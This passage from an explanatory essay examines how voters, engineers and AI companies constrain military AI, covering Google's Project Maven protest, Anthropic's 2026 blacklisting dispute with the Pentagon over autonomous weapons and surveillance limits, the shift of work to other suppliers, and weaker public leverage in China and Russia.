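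General distrust of a rival seems to affect public support for military AI much less than news of the rival's weapons does. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who distrusted Russia were only slightly more favourable to military AI. Support differed by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale between people who completely trusted Russia and those who completely distrusted it, compared with about 2.7 points between those with the weakest and strongest belief that AI benefits society. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including the United States.

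If voters drop their objections when a rival builds the weapons, they restrain their own government less. In the trust dilemma with invented numbers, a state held back only if it was more than 50% confident that its rival would too. Suppose public anger lowers the value of building by 0.5. If voters stay angry whatever the rival does, that threshold falls to 25%. If they forgive a government whose rival has also built the weapons, it falls only to 40%. Voters also can't check what a rival has built, so their government could weaken their objections by falsely claiming that the rival has the weapons.

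### Engineers and Project Maven

Engineers have an advantage over voters because governments need their skills. Many AI researchers signed the 2015 open letter, and opposition in the field goes well beyond the signatories. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons by others in their field, but objected less to other military work, especially logistics.

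Engineers can influence which military work their company accepts, as Google's staff showed in 2018. Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven recognise objects in drone video. The software was not a weapon, but thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons.

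The protest changed Google more than the Pentagon. Maven continued with other contractors, and in 2026 it helped American forces choose targets in Iran. Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. That December its Gemini model became the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Google lost little revenue by giving in to its engineers in 2018, because the contract was a tiny part of its business. As military AI contracts grow, companies will have more to lose by listening to their staff.

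### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

The Arms Control Association reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The later dates in the dispute, up to March, come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

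- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
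- **27 August:** Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two legal designations behind the blacklisting.
- **25 September:** An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Amodei said he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI models were not reliable enough to run them, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic might therefore drop its limit if its models improved, but better models would not remove the moral objection that most opponents gave in the Ipsos poll.

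The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its software may support. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the court's majority agreed that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not let the government blacklist a company for enforcing its own limits openly and honestly.

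Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which hardly fits a real fear of sabotage. But *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore protect only its right to refuse without punishment, and would not make the Pentagon accept the limit.

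The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. No decision had been publicly reported by early December.

### Whether refusal only moves the work elsewhere

Sceptics say that a company's refusal only sends the work to a competitor, and the Pentagon's experience mostly supports them. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September. The Maven work had moved months earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. Michael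 is not a neutral source, because Anthropic is suing his department, but the Pentagon clearly had suitable replacements.

Soon after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

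A government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do the work, and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be only about 33%. In reality, companies influence each other's decisions. One company's refusal might encourage others to refuse, but the chance to take over its contract gives them a good reason to accept.

Defenders of refusal reply that it still causes delay, raises costs and sets a precedent. The Pentagon did miss its own 180-day deadline of 2 September, but Michael expected to finish by the end of that month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon now uses several, so the next refusal will probably cause less disruption.

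Anthropic was probably harmed more than the Pentagon. It lost the government's classified work, and defence contractors are not allowed to use Claude on Pentagon projects.

The precedent could still help either side. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the ruling stands, other companies will know that they can lose much more than one contract if they refuse. They can draw the same lesson from the White House's June memorandum, which orders an end to some contracts of this kind.

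The dispute did, however, bring autonomous weapons to public attention. Just Security observes that until recently mostly specialists and campaigners discussed the subject. The Arms Control Association attributes the Senate's recent interest partly to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. If the Senate's draft rules became law, they would apply to weapons from every supplier, including those that never objected. Refusing to supply software may therefore restrain governments more by prompting legislation than by denying them the software.

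Much of the software that lets a small drone recognise a vehicle comes from firms that exist to sell weapons, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cannot stop that work by refusing to do it. They might have more influence over software that plans operations or commands large numbers of different drones, which the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme lacked. But if all three refused, the Pentagon would have a strong reason to pay defence companies to catch up.

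### Comparable pressure in China and Russia

In 2018, Chinese and Russian respondents opposed fully autonomous weapons about as often as people elsewhere. But Ipsos cautions that its online samples in both countries were more affluent and better connected than the population. People in a country that punishes dissent may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. In the 2026 survey, which did not include Russia, Chinese respondents were more favourable to military AI in general than Europeans were.

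Public opinion has few ways to affect policy in Russia or China. Neither government faces competitive elections, and in 2022 Russia made it an offence to "discredit" its armed forces. A Chinese company that objected to a military order could not expect a court to rule against the defence ministry the way Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon. Some suppliers, including the maker of the Swarm-2 drones, are state-owned.

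Engineers in both countries can still refuse quietly, by choosing other work or by leaving. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022. This probably made military software harder to develop, but Russia fielded the V2U three years later. The departures depended on open borders and employers abroad, and many who left were escaping conscription or sanctions rather than objecting to a weapon.

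Public pressure is therefore likely to restrain the United States more than China or Russia. American officials can argue that this leaves their country at a disadvantage, and the experiments suggest that many voters would listen. Open disputes could also reassure a rival, because in Baliga and Sjöström's model, seeing one side's intentions may be enough to reassure the other. So far, the dispute with Anthropic has probably had the opposite effect. Chinese planners have seen the Pentagon blacklist a major supplier rather than accept a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons. They cannot tell whether the Pentagon wants the weapons or just objects to a company setting the rules.
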